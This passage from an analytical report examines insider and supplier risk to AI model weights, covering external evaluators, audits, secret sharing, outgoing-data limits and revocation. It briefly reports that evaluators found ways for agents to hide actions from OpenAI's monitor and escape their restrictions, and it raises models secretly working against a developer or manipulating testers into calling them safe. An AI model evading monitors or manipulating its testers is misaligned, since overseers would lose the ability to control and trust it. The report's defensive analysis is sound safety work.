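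METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the second level receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those at the first level do narrow studies and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

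OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger Zvi describes each agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behavior in a single large training run, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

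Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and have not been asked to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the announcement as a retreat. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge, but the current terms fall well short of METR's at Anthropic.

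The evaluators' employers also differ in their financial ties to the developers. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic has said evaluators should be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. But Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

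The six people at Anthropic work for METR, but Anthropic issues their equipment and can presumably close their accounts. CNA does not report who vets them. The developer should record who vets each embedded evaluator, because an employer's ordinary hiring checks may not be strict enough for someone who will work inside an AI company.

### Scrutiny and exposure

A developer that invites evaluators in to check its safety claims gives a few more people privileged access. If each person has the illustrative 0.1% yearly chance of compromise used earlier, adding six evaluators to 200 outside access holders raises the chance that at least one is compromised from about 18.1% to 18.6%. This probably understates the added risk, since embedded evaluators know more than most outsiders and are more attractive targets. But they add a new way for one person to cause a catastrophe only if one of them can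 reach a full cut set. That is less likely if they can read widely but can't change systems or approve anything, though they might still obtain credentials or learn of a weakness they could use.

The benefit can be large. In a pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. An in-house map that counted the monitoring as a safeguard, or listed the agents as having only their restricted permissions, would have been wrong. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that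 affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The pilot took place before Altman's pledge, under strict security terms. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who used company devices that never left the building, so a bribed evaluator would have struggled to carry files out. But the evaluators produced a 61-page report on the system's weaknesses, which would be valuable to an attacker until all of them were fixed. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may learn about weaknesses in both developers' systems. Each developer would want to know whether the same people work at both companies and where METR keeps its notes.

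Testers also matter to claims about manipulation by AI systems, because they work all day with unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards. A misaligned model might try to persuade a tester to report that it is safe, which could influence the decision to release it even if the tester has no permission to change anything. Dassanayake and colleagues measure how susceptible the developer's employees are to manipulation, so a developer that relies on their method should include its testers in that group.

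Some protections for the developer's secrets make the evaluation less useful. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators could not say publicly where the company had made redactions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR has proposed letting evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly and disclose the limits on their access. Private interviews would let employees speak more freely, but would also let a dishonest employee or evaluator pass on secrets unobserved.

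Revoking access involves a similar conflict. A developer needs to be able to shut out a compromised evaluator within minutes, but an evaluator who can lose access at any time may hesitate to criticize the company. The developer could keep the power to suspend an account immediately, but promise to announce any suspension publicly and let the evaluator's employer send a replacement. This would protect its systems without letting it quietly end an evaluation it disliked.

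On balance, external evaluators are worth the added security risk if their access is mostly read-only and the developer tests what else they can reach. Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators, which limits the evaluation somewhat but also protects information that a thief would need to run stolen weights. The case for unsupervised access to raw weights is much weaker, because a developer can let evaluators run most experiments on its own machines.

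### Proposals for safer testing

After the incidents, Anthropic called for test environments to meet the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. It said checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests, how testers handle credentials, and when a test must stop.

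Irregular plans to document each test's setup with its customers, check fictional names before every run, expand human review of what models do, and create an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It also wants rules for sharing transcripts after an incident. It says ordinary monitoring tools are poorly suited to its tests because they flag the attacks a model is supposed to carry out. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that he would have expected a testing company to solve this problem before offering its services. Woodward added that the plan has no dates, no named people in charge and no criteria outsiders could use to check progress.

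Some of these measures would still let one person at the vendor open the network. A written description of the setup, for example, would not prevent this if nobody compares it with the machines. A better check would be for the developer to run its own program inside the test environment before the model starts, and withhold the model if the program can reach the internet. An engineer at the vendor could then no longer expose the model by changing one setting before the test. The developer would have to keep checking during the test, since the engineer could also open the network later.

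A person quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) said that by early August Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new containment process. This is the safest choice for now, but it makes the tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A developer that relies on offline tests may therefore underestimate what its model could do for an attacker after release.

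## Evidence about another organization's controls

A developer can look up which of its own engineers may approve a transfer of model weights, and it can test the approval system. It usually can't do either at a cloud provider, a data vendor or a testing firm such as Irregular. It learns about the people there from the other company's promises, the company's descriptions of itself, and any independent checks.

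The value of evidence about a control depends on how likely the developer would be to see it even if the control were missing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that one engineer at its cloud provider can both read memory and change network rules. The provider answers on a questionnaire that nobody can. It would give this answer 95% of the time if it were true, but perhaps 70% of the time if it were false, because the person filling in the form may not have checked. The developer's estimate should fall only to about 16%.

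Suppose the provider instead lets a tester try the attack from an ordinary engineer's account, and the tester fails. If such a test fails 98% of the time when the route doesn't exist and 10% of the time when it does, the estimated probability that the route exists falls from 20% to about 2.5%. These figures are invented, but in practice, too, testing is probably much more informative than asking the provider.

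| Evidence | Who does the checking | What the developer learns | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nobody, until there is a dispute | What the supplier has promised | Whether the supplier keeps the promise |
| Questionnaire | The supplier's own staff | What the supplier believes, or wants customers to believe | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Certificate | A certification body | The supplier runs a recognized security program | Which people can do what |
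| Independent audit report | An outside auditor | Which controls the auditor tested, how and when | Subcontractors and the customer's own part |
| Shared logs | The developer, using the supplier's records | What people did | What people could do but have not done yet |
| Joint exercise | Both companies | Whether a particular attack works | Attacks nobody tried |
| Inspection | The developer or someone it sends | What the inspector sees and tests | Changes after the visit |

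Contract terms influence companies more than individuals. A supplier that fears losing a customer has a reason to watch its staff, but a technician who has taken a bribe has already decided to break the rules. Contracts matter mostly because they can entitle the developer to stronger evidence, such as logs and inspections. Developers can't always get such terms. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers of AI hardware have less leverage because there are few vendors.

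How useful a questionnaire is depends on its wording. A vendor can easily answer yes to "Do you separate duties?" without checking, but "Which jobs, if any, let one person read a customer's memory and change its network rules?" is harder to answer that way. With Microsoft's digital escorts, a question about who held the accounts would have produced a true answer that left out the engineers in China.

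Certificates have a similar weakness. ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known security certificate, confirms that a company has a system for managing security risks within a scope the company defines. If a cloud provider limits that scope to its sales software, the certificate is not evidence about its data centers.

A developer and its provider can test the no-single-person claim in an afternoon by having one of the provider's engineers try to copy a dummy model without help. If the engineer succeeds, the claim is false. If the engineer fails, the claim is still unproven, because the exercise rules out only the routes that the engineer tried.

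### Reading a SOC 2 report

The independent report a developer is most likely to receive from a supplier is a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm prepares under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The Journal of Accountancy explains that the report covers the supplier's description of its system and the design and effectiveness of its controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The journal also warns that having the report does not relieve the customer of responsibility for the risk.

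In a Type 1 report, an auditor judges whether an organization's controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Only a Type 2 report gives a developer evidence that the organization's staff followed the rules when no auditor was present.

The period an audit tests always ends before the developer reads the report. If the period runs from October to September and the developer completes its safety case the following March, the last five months are untested. Suppliers often cover this gap with a bridge letter saying that nothing important has changed. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, points out that the letter is not audit evidence and is generally insufficient on its own.

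Auditors usually test samples, which provide better evidence that a control normally works than that nobody can get around it. Suppose a provider granted staff access 2,000 times during the audit period, and five of those grants gave one person too much power. Any one of the five would make the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe false, but an auditor who checks 25 grants at random has about a 94% chance of missing all five.

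The developer also needs to know how the auditor treated the supplier's own subcontractors, which accountants call subservice organizations. Under one of two methods, the carve-out method, the supplier excludes a subcontractor's services from its system description and the auditor excludes them from the examination. The supplier still has to state what the subcontractor does and what types of controls it expects to find there, according to the audit firm Schneider Downs. The supplier's auditor does not test these assumed controls at the subcontractor.

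Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the relevant controls of both the company and its subcontractor and gives an opinion that covers both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. This is better evidence but harder to arrange. The audit firm Linford & Co notes that the subcontractor has to provide its own formal assertion and letter of representation. A small data vendor would probably struggle to get Amazon or Google to agree to this.

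Both kinds of report also list complementary user entity controls, which are things the supplier assumes its customers do. In Open Exam Prep's example, a payroll company may calculate wages correctly only if the customer approves changes to the employee records and reviews the payroll before release. The payroll company's auditor doesn't visit each customer to check that it does this.

The AICPA also has a broader examination that covers a company's whole cybersecurity program. In this examination, management is responsible for all the program's controls and must describe them all, including those that third parties operate. A developer that commissioned this examination could not leave out the controls its cloud provider operates, and it would still need evidence from the provider.

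### A gap between two clean reports

Suppose a developer runs its model on rented servers. When a server fails, one of the provider's support engineers can ask for access to the running machine, including its memory. The provider's system grants access only after the developer approves.

The developer's SOC 2 report does not cover the cloud provider's controls. It lists the controls the provider is expected to have, including one that keeps the provider's staff out of the memory of customers' systems unless the customer agrees. The auditor for the provider's own SOC 2 report sampled support requests and found that, in every one, staff got access only after the customer approved it. The provider assumes that its customers have controls of their own, including a review of each request before they approve it. Both auditors gave clean opinions.

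During an outage, an engineer at the developer sets the approval tool to accept all support requests automatically, and nobody changes it back. The route to the weights used to be:

memory access = support request AND customer approval

The second input is now always true, so any support engineer at the provider can get access by requesting it. An engineer who can also change the network rules controls a full cut set and could take the weights without anyone else's help.

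Neither auditor made a mistake. The provider's auditor correctly found that the system waited for approval. The developer's auditor excluded the provider's staff from the examination. That auditor may have confirmed that the developer reads the provider's report each year, but a review in January would not reveal a setting that changed in March.

Schellman, an audit firm, says companies that use a carve-out should ask whether they have put the customer controls in the subcontractor's report in place and are performing them effectively. In this example, the developer could test this by having the provider send a request that any careful approver would reject. The test would take minutes, but both companies would have to take part.

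### Assume-guarantee reasoning

In the example, each company makes a promise that depends on the other. Computer scientists have studied such promises since the early 1980s, when Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, and separately Cliff Jones, looked for ways to prove the correctness of programs with several parts running at once. Examining all the parts together quickly becomes unmanageable, so in assume-guarantee reasoning the analyst proves a conditional statement about each part and then combines the statements.

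A common notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, which means that part M guarantees property G as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption A. Let P be the provider and D the developer. The simplest rule is:

> If ⟨true⟩ P ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ D ⟨G⟩, then P and D together guarantee G.

Here "true" means that the provider's guarantee depends on no assumptions. A could be "no one person on the provider's side can obtain readable weights", and G could be the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe across the whole system. The developer can then check its own side without examining the provider's. The rule does not apply in the outage example because the provider guaranteed A only for customers who review their requests, so the first premise fails.

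The developer can fix this by proving that it does review them, but the proof must not rely on the provider's guarantee. Suppose the developer's approvers read requests carefully only if the provider has screened out the bad ones, and the provider screens requests only if the approvers read them carefully. If both companies stop, neither has broken its promise, because each promised to act only if the other did. In logical terms, "if A then G" and "if G then A" are both true when A and G are both false.

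Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, among others, showed that circular promises can be sound under stricter conditions. Both promises must hold at the start, and each part must keep its promise for at least one step after the other breaks its own. Then neither can be the first to fail. Two companies could imitate this by inspecting both sides on the same day and agreeing that neither may relax its checks until the other has reported a failure. But people forget and cut corners, so the proof applies only to the extent that both companies' systems enforce the agreement.

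### Modular safety cases

Safety engineers faced a similar problem when aircraft makers began running several functions on shared computers. They didn't want to rewrite the whole safety case whenever one function changed. In the early 2000s, Tim Kelly of the University of York described how to divide a safety case into modules with defined interfaces. Each interface lists the claims the module supports, the claims it needs from other modules, and the context in which its claims hold, such as definitions and operating conditions.

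An away goal is a claim that one module of a safety case uses but another module supports. To connect two modules, the analyst matches the needed claim to the supported one, checks that their contexts don't conflict, and records the match in a safety case contract. If one module changes, engineers check the contract first to see whether the change affects the rest. A developer's safety case could have the away goal "nobody on the cloud provider's side can obtain readable weights alone", which the provider's module would have to support.

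The provider could list the combinations of relevant permissions that any one person can reach, for example {memory} and {network rules}, without naming anyone, and guarantee that nobody can reach more than one of these combinations. The developer would add an anonymous person to its authority map for each combination and apply its own rules to these people.

This can still miss routes that cross between the companies twice. Suppose a network engineer at the provider can intercept password-reset emails sent to the developer's staff. The engineer takes over the account of the developer's employee who approves support requests, then uses it to approve the engineer's own access to memory at the provider. The provider's list shows only that this engineer can reach network rules. The developer can trace the whole route only if the provider also discloses its rule that anyone the customer approves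 can read memory.

A developer can combine a provider's guarantee with its own analysis only if five conditions hold:

1. Both companies mean the same catastrophe. A provider may guarantee that its staff can't steal customer data, while the developer also worries about someone running the model without its filters. Current standards don't help much here. The Foundation for American Innovation found that they lack definitions of weights and checkpoints as critical data and a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft.
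2. Both mean the same thing by "one person". If the provider counts accounts, someone with two accounts looks like two people. A manager whose staff follow orders, or a freelancer who works for both companies, can also hold more power than either company records.
3. The guarantee covers the period in which the developer relies on it. A report on last year's controls supports a claim about this year only if somebody has checked for changes.
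4. The two guarantees don't depend on each other in a circle, unless they meet the stricter conditions for circular promises.
5. Fourth parties are included. A guarantee about the provider's employees is no use if a subcontractor's technician can do the same things.

The fifth condition can weaken the claim considerably even when every company is honest. If the developer needs guarantees from three companies, and each guarantee independently has a 95% chance of being true, there is about a 14% chance that at least one is false.

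### Nuclear plants and their contractors

American nuclear power plants have long depended on workers they don't employ. Plants need a large temporary workforce when they shut down for refueling or major repairs, and many of these workers then move to the next plant, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010). An NRC rule, 10 CFR 73.56, sets out what the plants must know about these workers (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*).

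A plant may accept all or part of a contractor's or vendor's screening program, but only the plant can grant unescorted access, and it remains responsible for the program's effectiveness. Screening includes checks of identity, employment, credit, criminal record and character, and a psychological assessment. The rule covers visitors to the site and anyone whose duties let them take electronic actions, on site or remotely, that could harm the plant's safety or security. A developer that used the same test would include a cloud engineer who never enters its offices.

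The plant must audit screening services about once a year if the contractor's staff work off site or without the plant's daily supervision, and the same applies to subcontractors. Its contracts must let it audit contractors and subcontractors at any time, including without notice, and take away copies of documents. Plants can share an audit, which spares a contractor dozens of similar visits, but each plant must identify any services it relies on that the shared audit didn't cover and have those audited too. An equivalent duty for AI developers would have required someone to look for the approval setting in the outage example.

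The history of the rule shows why it includes audits. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-59* (September 1991), published five months after the rule, described continuing problems with contractors and subcontractors. One contractor certified a worker before an inquiry about that person was complete, then did nothing when it received information that would have led to a refusal. A union official falsely certified that several people had been members for three years, which exempted them from background checks. In another case, someone allegedly took a psychological test in a motel room while another person called out the "correct" answers. Some falsification allegedly happened because contractors pressed subcontractors to certify a given number of workers by a given date.

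Plants found some of these problems through their own audits. The plant discovered the contractor's failure to act by reading the contractor's files, and the NRC recommended calling applicants' former employers and references to check what the contractor had reported. This is good evidence that checking with the original source is more useful than rereading a supplier's paperwork. The notice doesn't establish how common falsification was, because it mixes confirmed cases with allegations and gives no overall rate.

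Even accurate screening has limits. Sharif Mobley worked as a laborer at six American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access, and by March 2010 he was under arrest in Yemen as a suspected member of al Qaeda. NRC managers told the NRC Office of the Inspector General there was no evidence of radicalization before his last job at a plant in New Jersey. An investigation later found that he had made remarks to coworkers about holy war, and that a colleague who had known him since 2002 knew about them. Plants train workers to report worrying behavior, but NRC inspectors said that training was essentially about recognizing substance abuse. A developer that asks a vendor's staff to report suspicious approaches should check that their training covers persuasion and blackmail by AI systems, not only drugs or debts.

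The NRC has also had trouble with the rule's wording. Plants must "validate" each worker's Social Security number or, for a foreign national, immigration status, but the regulation doesn't define "validate". Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations of 10 CFR 73.56 Requirements*, told NRC staff not to cite plants for certain violations of this requirement until June 30, 2027, partly because inspectors lacked clear criteria. The memo is the fifth revision of guidance from 2020. Plants that rely on contractors must still make sure the contractors validate identities. AI developers shouldn't expect a contract phrase such as "appropriate vetting" to mean much if a regulator with decades of experience needs years to settle what counts as checking someone's identity.

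The rule may soon change. In June 2026, the NRC proposed revising its security requirements to make them more efficient (NRC, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* reports that the proposal covers access authorization and would replace prescriptive rules with criteria based on performance and risk.

Nuclear screening reduces the chance that a worker is dishonest. Similar evidence about a supplier's staff would help a developer estimate how likely a compromise is, but the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe needs evidence about permissions. The closest equivalent in the nuclear rule is the list of people allowed into each vital area, which contains the most important equipment. Managers must limit the list to people who continue to need access and reapprove it at least every 31 days.

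### The EU's register of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. For services that support a critical or important function, such as processing payments, the register must also include the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. It ranks each company by its place in the supply chain, with a direct supplier first and its subcontractor second.

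For these important services, the contract must give the firm and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. If inspections would affect the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Firms can use certificates and shared audits, but under the detailed rules they can't rely over time on a supplier's certificates and audit reports alone.

In a 2024 trial of these registers run by the EU's financial supervisors, only 6.5% of submissions passed every data quality check, according to the consultancy EY. Half of the rest failed no more than five of the 116 checks. Most submissions were incomplete, but together they listed more than 25,000 contracts with about 10,000 suppliers. Firms were practicing and may have started with their most important functions, so the trial is weak evidence about registers today. It does suggest that a developer's first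 list of fourth parties will have many errors.

Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers on which many firms depend. In November 2025 they named the first critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they can now inspect these suppliers directly. A single regulator can examine a provider on behalf of thousands of customers, most of which could never inspect its data centers themselves. The inspections are meant to keep financial services running and secure, so supervisors might never check whether one technician could copy a model.

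DORA's register would help a developer find companies missing from its map, but it lists companies and contracts, and the developer also needs to know what each person at those companies can do. It would be sensible to combine a register that includes fourth parties with a nuclear-style right to audit any listed company whose staff can access the model.

### Confidentiality and the trusted auditor

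A supplier may object that it can't answer a developer's questions without helping attackers. For example, a thief could use a list of the jobs whose holders can read memory to decide whom to bribe. A supplier also owes confidentiality to its other customers. Such concerns may be why Anthropic's Jason Clinton would not discuss specific cloud partnerships with Habryka.

The objection is a good reason not to publish camera positions or administrators' names, but a weaker reason to withhold the conclusion. Knowing that no single employee can obtain the weights would hardly help a thief, and might discourage one. If a single employee can obtain them, publishing that would be dangerous, but then the developer and its provider should be fixing the problem. The inspector general's audit of nuclear screening is an example of partial disclosure. The public version has whole pages blacked out, including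 the wording of at least one recommendation, but readers still learn that the auditors saw room for improvement in training, database access and screening.

A trusted auditor can check the details in confidence and publish only the result. This is better than a private conversation because the auditor can state a conclusion publicly, describe how the audit team reached it, and lose business or face a lawsuit if it was careless. Clinton also sent Habryka some brief comments off the record, but they gave other readers no evidence because Habryka could not pass them on.

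Existing audits would probably need changes to answer the developer's question. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), from an industry body, call for independent assessments at least once a year and cover subjects such as isolation between customers, logging and supply chains. In one check, auditors determine whether the provider clearly defines the separation of duties between its security and application teams. A provider could pass this check even if one administrator held accounts in both teams. NCC Group addressed more relevant questions in its review of Amazon's Nitro, but it assessed the design without hands-on testing. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer can see the developer's side of the arrangement, but they would need the provider's permission to examine a data center.

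To support the no-single-person claim, an auditor would have to attest to the following:

- During stated dates and for named systems, no one person could obtain readable weights, disable specified safeguards or cause any other catastrophe on the developer's list.
- "Person" meant a human being with all of his or her accounts, and the auditor considered managers, subcontractors' staff and anyone able to grant themselves further access.
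- The auditor examined every relevant permission, not a sample, and tried to defeat the most important controls. If the auditor only read documents or interviewed staff, the attestation should state this.
- The conclusion depends on a stated list of customer controls, and a named party tested each one during the same period.
- The attestation lists every supplier the auditor did not examine, every exception, and how the provider will report later changes.

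Auditors may be reluctant to attest that no single person at a supplier could cause a catastrophe. They normally offer "reasonable assurance", which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. A claim that nobody could do something is also harder to support than a claim that a control worked in the cases tested. An attestation would fall far short of proving that the yearly risk is as low as one in a million. It could still be better evidence than the supplier's word, because the auditor might find someone with too much power when looking for such people.

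The auditor's independence matters because the supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor. The alleged fake certifications from Delve, which sold LiteLLM help with certification, are an extreme example of what can go wrong. Developers that use the same cloud could jointly hire one auditor, as nuclear plants can, and each could then check whether the audit covered the chips, regions and services it uses. The auditor would need access to every provider's most sensitive controls and would know their weaknesses, so the developers would also have to add the audit team to their maps.

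Habryka asked Clinton whether any of the three cloud providers could extract the weights with an executive's support. That question was specific enough for such an auditor to answer yes or no for each provider. The auditor could include the dates and the list of assumptions without describing any security controls. No such opinion appears to be public.

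## Safeguards that hold for people the map leaves out

An auditor can look for people with too much power only at companies the developer knows about. A developer that doubts its map is complete can put a barrier around the model weights that stops anyone without certain permissions, including people the map leaves out.

Suppose, in the terms of the formal test, that every minimal cut set for stealing the weights contains the same two permissions, a and b. Nobody who lacks either one can steal the weights alone. The developer then needs to know only who can obtain a, who can obtain b, and whether anyone can obtain both, without tracing what every technician, freelancer and library maintainer can reach. But a single route around this barrier would be a cut set without a or b, and anyone might hold every permission in it.

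### Approval from two organizations

Multi-party authorization is the most familiar barrier of this kind. In the version Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who wants access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

If both approvers work for the developer, they may report to the same manager or use the same login system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for RAND's fifth and highest security level, requires two authorized people for critical operations on the most capable models. At least one must come from the most thoroughly vetted group, but both can work for the same company.

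A developer could require the second approval to come from another organization, such as an auditor or a government institute. A manager at the developer could not order the outside approver to agree, and an AI system inside the developer would presumably know less about whom to approach at the other organization. But the outside approver would also know less about the developer's work and might approve anything plausible, as Microsoft's digital escorts did. Outside approval therefore suits rare actions with a clear rule, such as copying the weights to a new data center, but would be unworkable for everyday research.

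The person who runs the software that counts approvals may be able to change the required number from two to one.

### Splitting a key with secret sharing

Secret sharing uses mathematics instead of the counting software. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights, into n shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

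When k is 2, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 42. The computer that creates the shares picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates 42 + 17x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by a prime number, here 97. The three shares are 59, 76 and 93. Together, the holders of the first and third shares can work out that the line rises by 34 over two steps, so the slope is 17 and the secret is 59 − 17 = 42. The first holder alone knows only one point on the line, which doesn't narrow down the secret because each of the 97 possible secrets fits that point with exactly one slope. Real keys are numbers of up to 78 digits, and a higher k needs a curve instead of a line.

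The choice of k is a compromise. If three organizations each have a 1% chance of being unreachable when the developer needs the key, and these chances are independent, a rule that requires all three shares fails about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for a rule that requires any two.

Secret sharing stops anyone who controls fewer than the k shares needed to rebuild the key, including people nobody has listed. It doesn't stop whoever controls the computer that creates the shares or the one that rebuilds the key, because both computers hold the whole key. Threshold cryptography can remove the need to rebuild it. Each organization uses its share on its own machine to do part of the decryption, and only the partial results are combined. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes this technique among its defenses against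 criminal syndicates and insiders. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so someone who can read the memory it runs in doesn't need the key. Confidential computing is one safeguard that can block this access.

### When two of three shares are really one

Suppose a developer splits its key into three shares, any two of which can recover it. The developer keeps one share and gives one each to its cloud provider and an escrow company (a firm that keeps valuables for others).

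| Share | Who holds it on paper | Where it is stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer | On a server that the developer rents from the cloud provider |
| 2 | The cloud provider | In the provider's own key service |
| 3 | The escrow company | In the company's vault, with an unencrypted backup on the same cloud |

If the provider's administrators can read rented servers and stored files, they can reach all three shares. The rule then becomes:

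key = at least two of: (developer OR cloud), cloud, (escrow OR cloud) = cloud OR (developer AND escrow)

The real threshold is one organization, or one person if a single administrator can reach any two of the three places. If the provider gives each place to a different team, it takes two people at the same company, and a manager above both teams may be able to direct them.

Suppose each organization independently has a 1% yearly chance that someone there gives an attacker everything the organization can reach. With three separate shares, the chance of losing the key would be about 0.03% a year. In this arrangement it is about 1%, roughly 34 times higher, and almost all of that risk comes from the cloud provider.

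The developer can fix this by keeping its share on a device in its own office and having the escrow company encrypt the backup with a key kept entirely outside the cloud. A list of the three custodians' names would not have revealed the problem. The developer had to ask each custodian where the share and every copy of it are stored, who runs those machines, and who can reset a lost login.

### Limits on outgoing data

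Model weights are very large files, so a developer can make theft slow by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. Unusual traffic would reveal a possible theft, which security systems could then block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. According to Anthropic's fuller report, setting the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

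For example, if a model is one terabyte and transfers are limited to 10 megabytes a second, a full copy takes 1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In that time, a person or an automated system has to notice the traffic, recognize it as a possible theft and cut the connection. A theft that starts at six on a Friday evening would finish at about ten on Saturday night, so a security team that works only on weekdays would miss it.

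A thief could change the 28 hours in either direction:

- Storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file four times smaller, at some cost in quality. The theft then takes about 7 hours.
- If ten data centers hold the model and each has its own limit of 10 megabytes a second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in under 3 hours.
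- A patient thief could use a tenth of the permitted speed and hide in ordinary traffic for 12 days. To catch this, the developer has to track the total sent to each destination over weeks as well as the speed.

Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to work even if nobody notices the theft. They call for hardware that caps the outgoing data rate so low that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. They don't give a figure, but for one terabyte to take a year, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 5,000 English words. To stay under such a cap, they suggest removing a model's written-out reasoning before its answers are sent out. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

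A limit on outgoing data stops anyone who can read the weights but can't change the limit. In the earlier worked example, one cloud engineer could read decrypted memory and change the network rules. If the limit is one of those rules, the engineer can lift it and send the terabyte in 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second, so the safeguard doesn't remove the cut set. The developer has to put the limit on equipment that people with access to memory can't configure, and send the alarm to someone outside that group.

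A fixed hardware limit doesn't stop a person from carrying a disk out. Thiergart and colleagues send larger transfers between sites on encrypted physical media, so the people who pack, carry and decrypt those disks also belong on the map.

Anthropic requires partners who host its models to have equivalent security, and the controls it names include audit logs, protection against insider threats and approval for model deployments. It does not name limits on outgoing data, though the list may be incomplete. Anthropic also wrote that it was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Each exception could let someone the map omits get around those controls.

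### Expiring access, separate environments and revocation

The barriers described so far protect one file. Vendors need some access to do their work, but a developer can limit what anyone at the vendor can do with that access.

| Safeguard | How it works | Whom it stops | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring access | The system ends a permission after a set time unless someone approves a new request | Former workers and thieves with old credentials | Whoever sets the time or approves renewals |
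| Separate environment | The vendor works on machines that hold only what it needs and can't connect to the rest | Anyone at the vendor who tries to get further in | Administrators of the boundary, or of a login system that both sides share |
| Fast revocation | One command closes all the vendor's accounts, keys and open sessions | Anyone using the vendor's access from then on | Whoever can restore the access or issue new credentials |

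If a support engineer needs two four-hour sessions a month, access that expires after each session leaves the account usable about 1% of the time. This protects well against a thief who finds an old password, but poorly against a bribed engineer, who can wait for the next session or report an invented fault. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this kind of temporary access for privileged accounts. Against more capable attackers, they add mandatory vacations and job rotation, because others may notice irregularities while the usual person is away. A developer could ask its vendors to do the same.

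The time limit on a key has to be short, because thieves may test a stolen key within half an hour, as some did in autumn 2026. A key that expires after 15 minutes will often be useless by the time a thief tries it, unless the thief can also reach the system that issues new ones.

Giving a vendor a separate environment limits a theft to what the vendor already has, as it did when Uber gave Fireworks its own storage environment. It therefore does little to protect a developer that puts an unreleased model without filters in that environment.

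A developer can cut off people it hasn't identified by revoking access for their whole vendor. If one of a vendor's 300 data workers is misusing an account, the developer can close all 300 accounts without knowing which worker it is. Revocation has to end open sessions as well as disable passwords, and it can't recover what someone has already copied, including other credentials, as Cursor found. A sensible rule would let one person suspend a vendor but require two to restore its access. A manipulated employee acting alone could then interrupt the vendor's work but could not reopen its access.

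Against a cloud provider, fast revocation is much less practical, because the developer would have to shut down its own model.

### The SL5 draft

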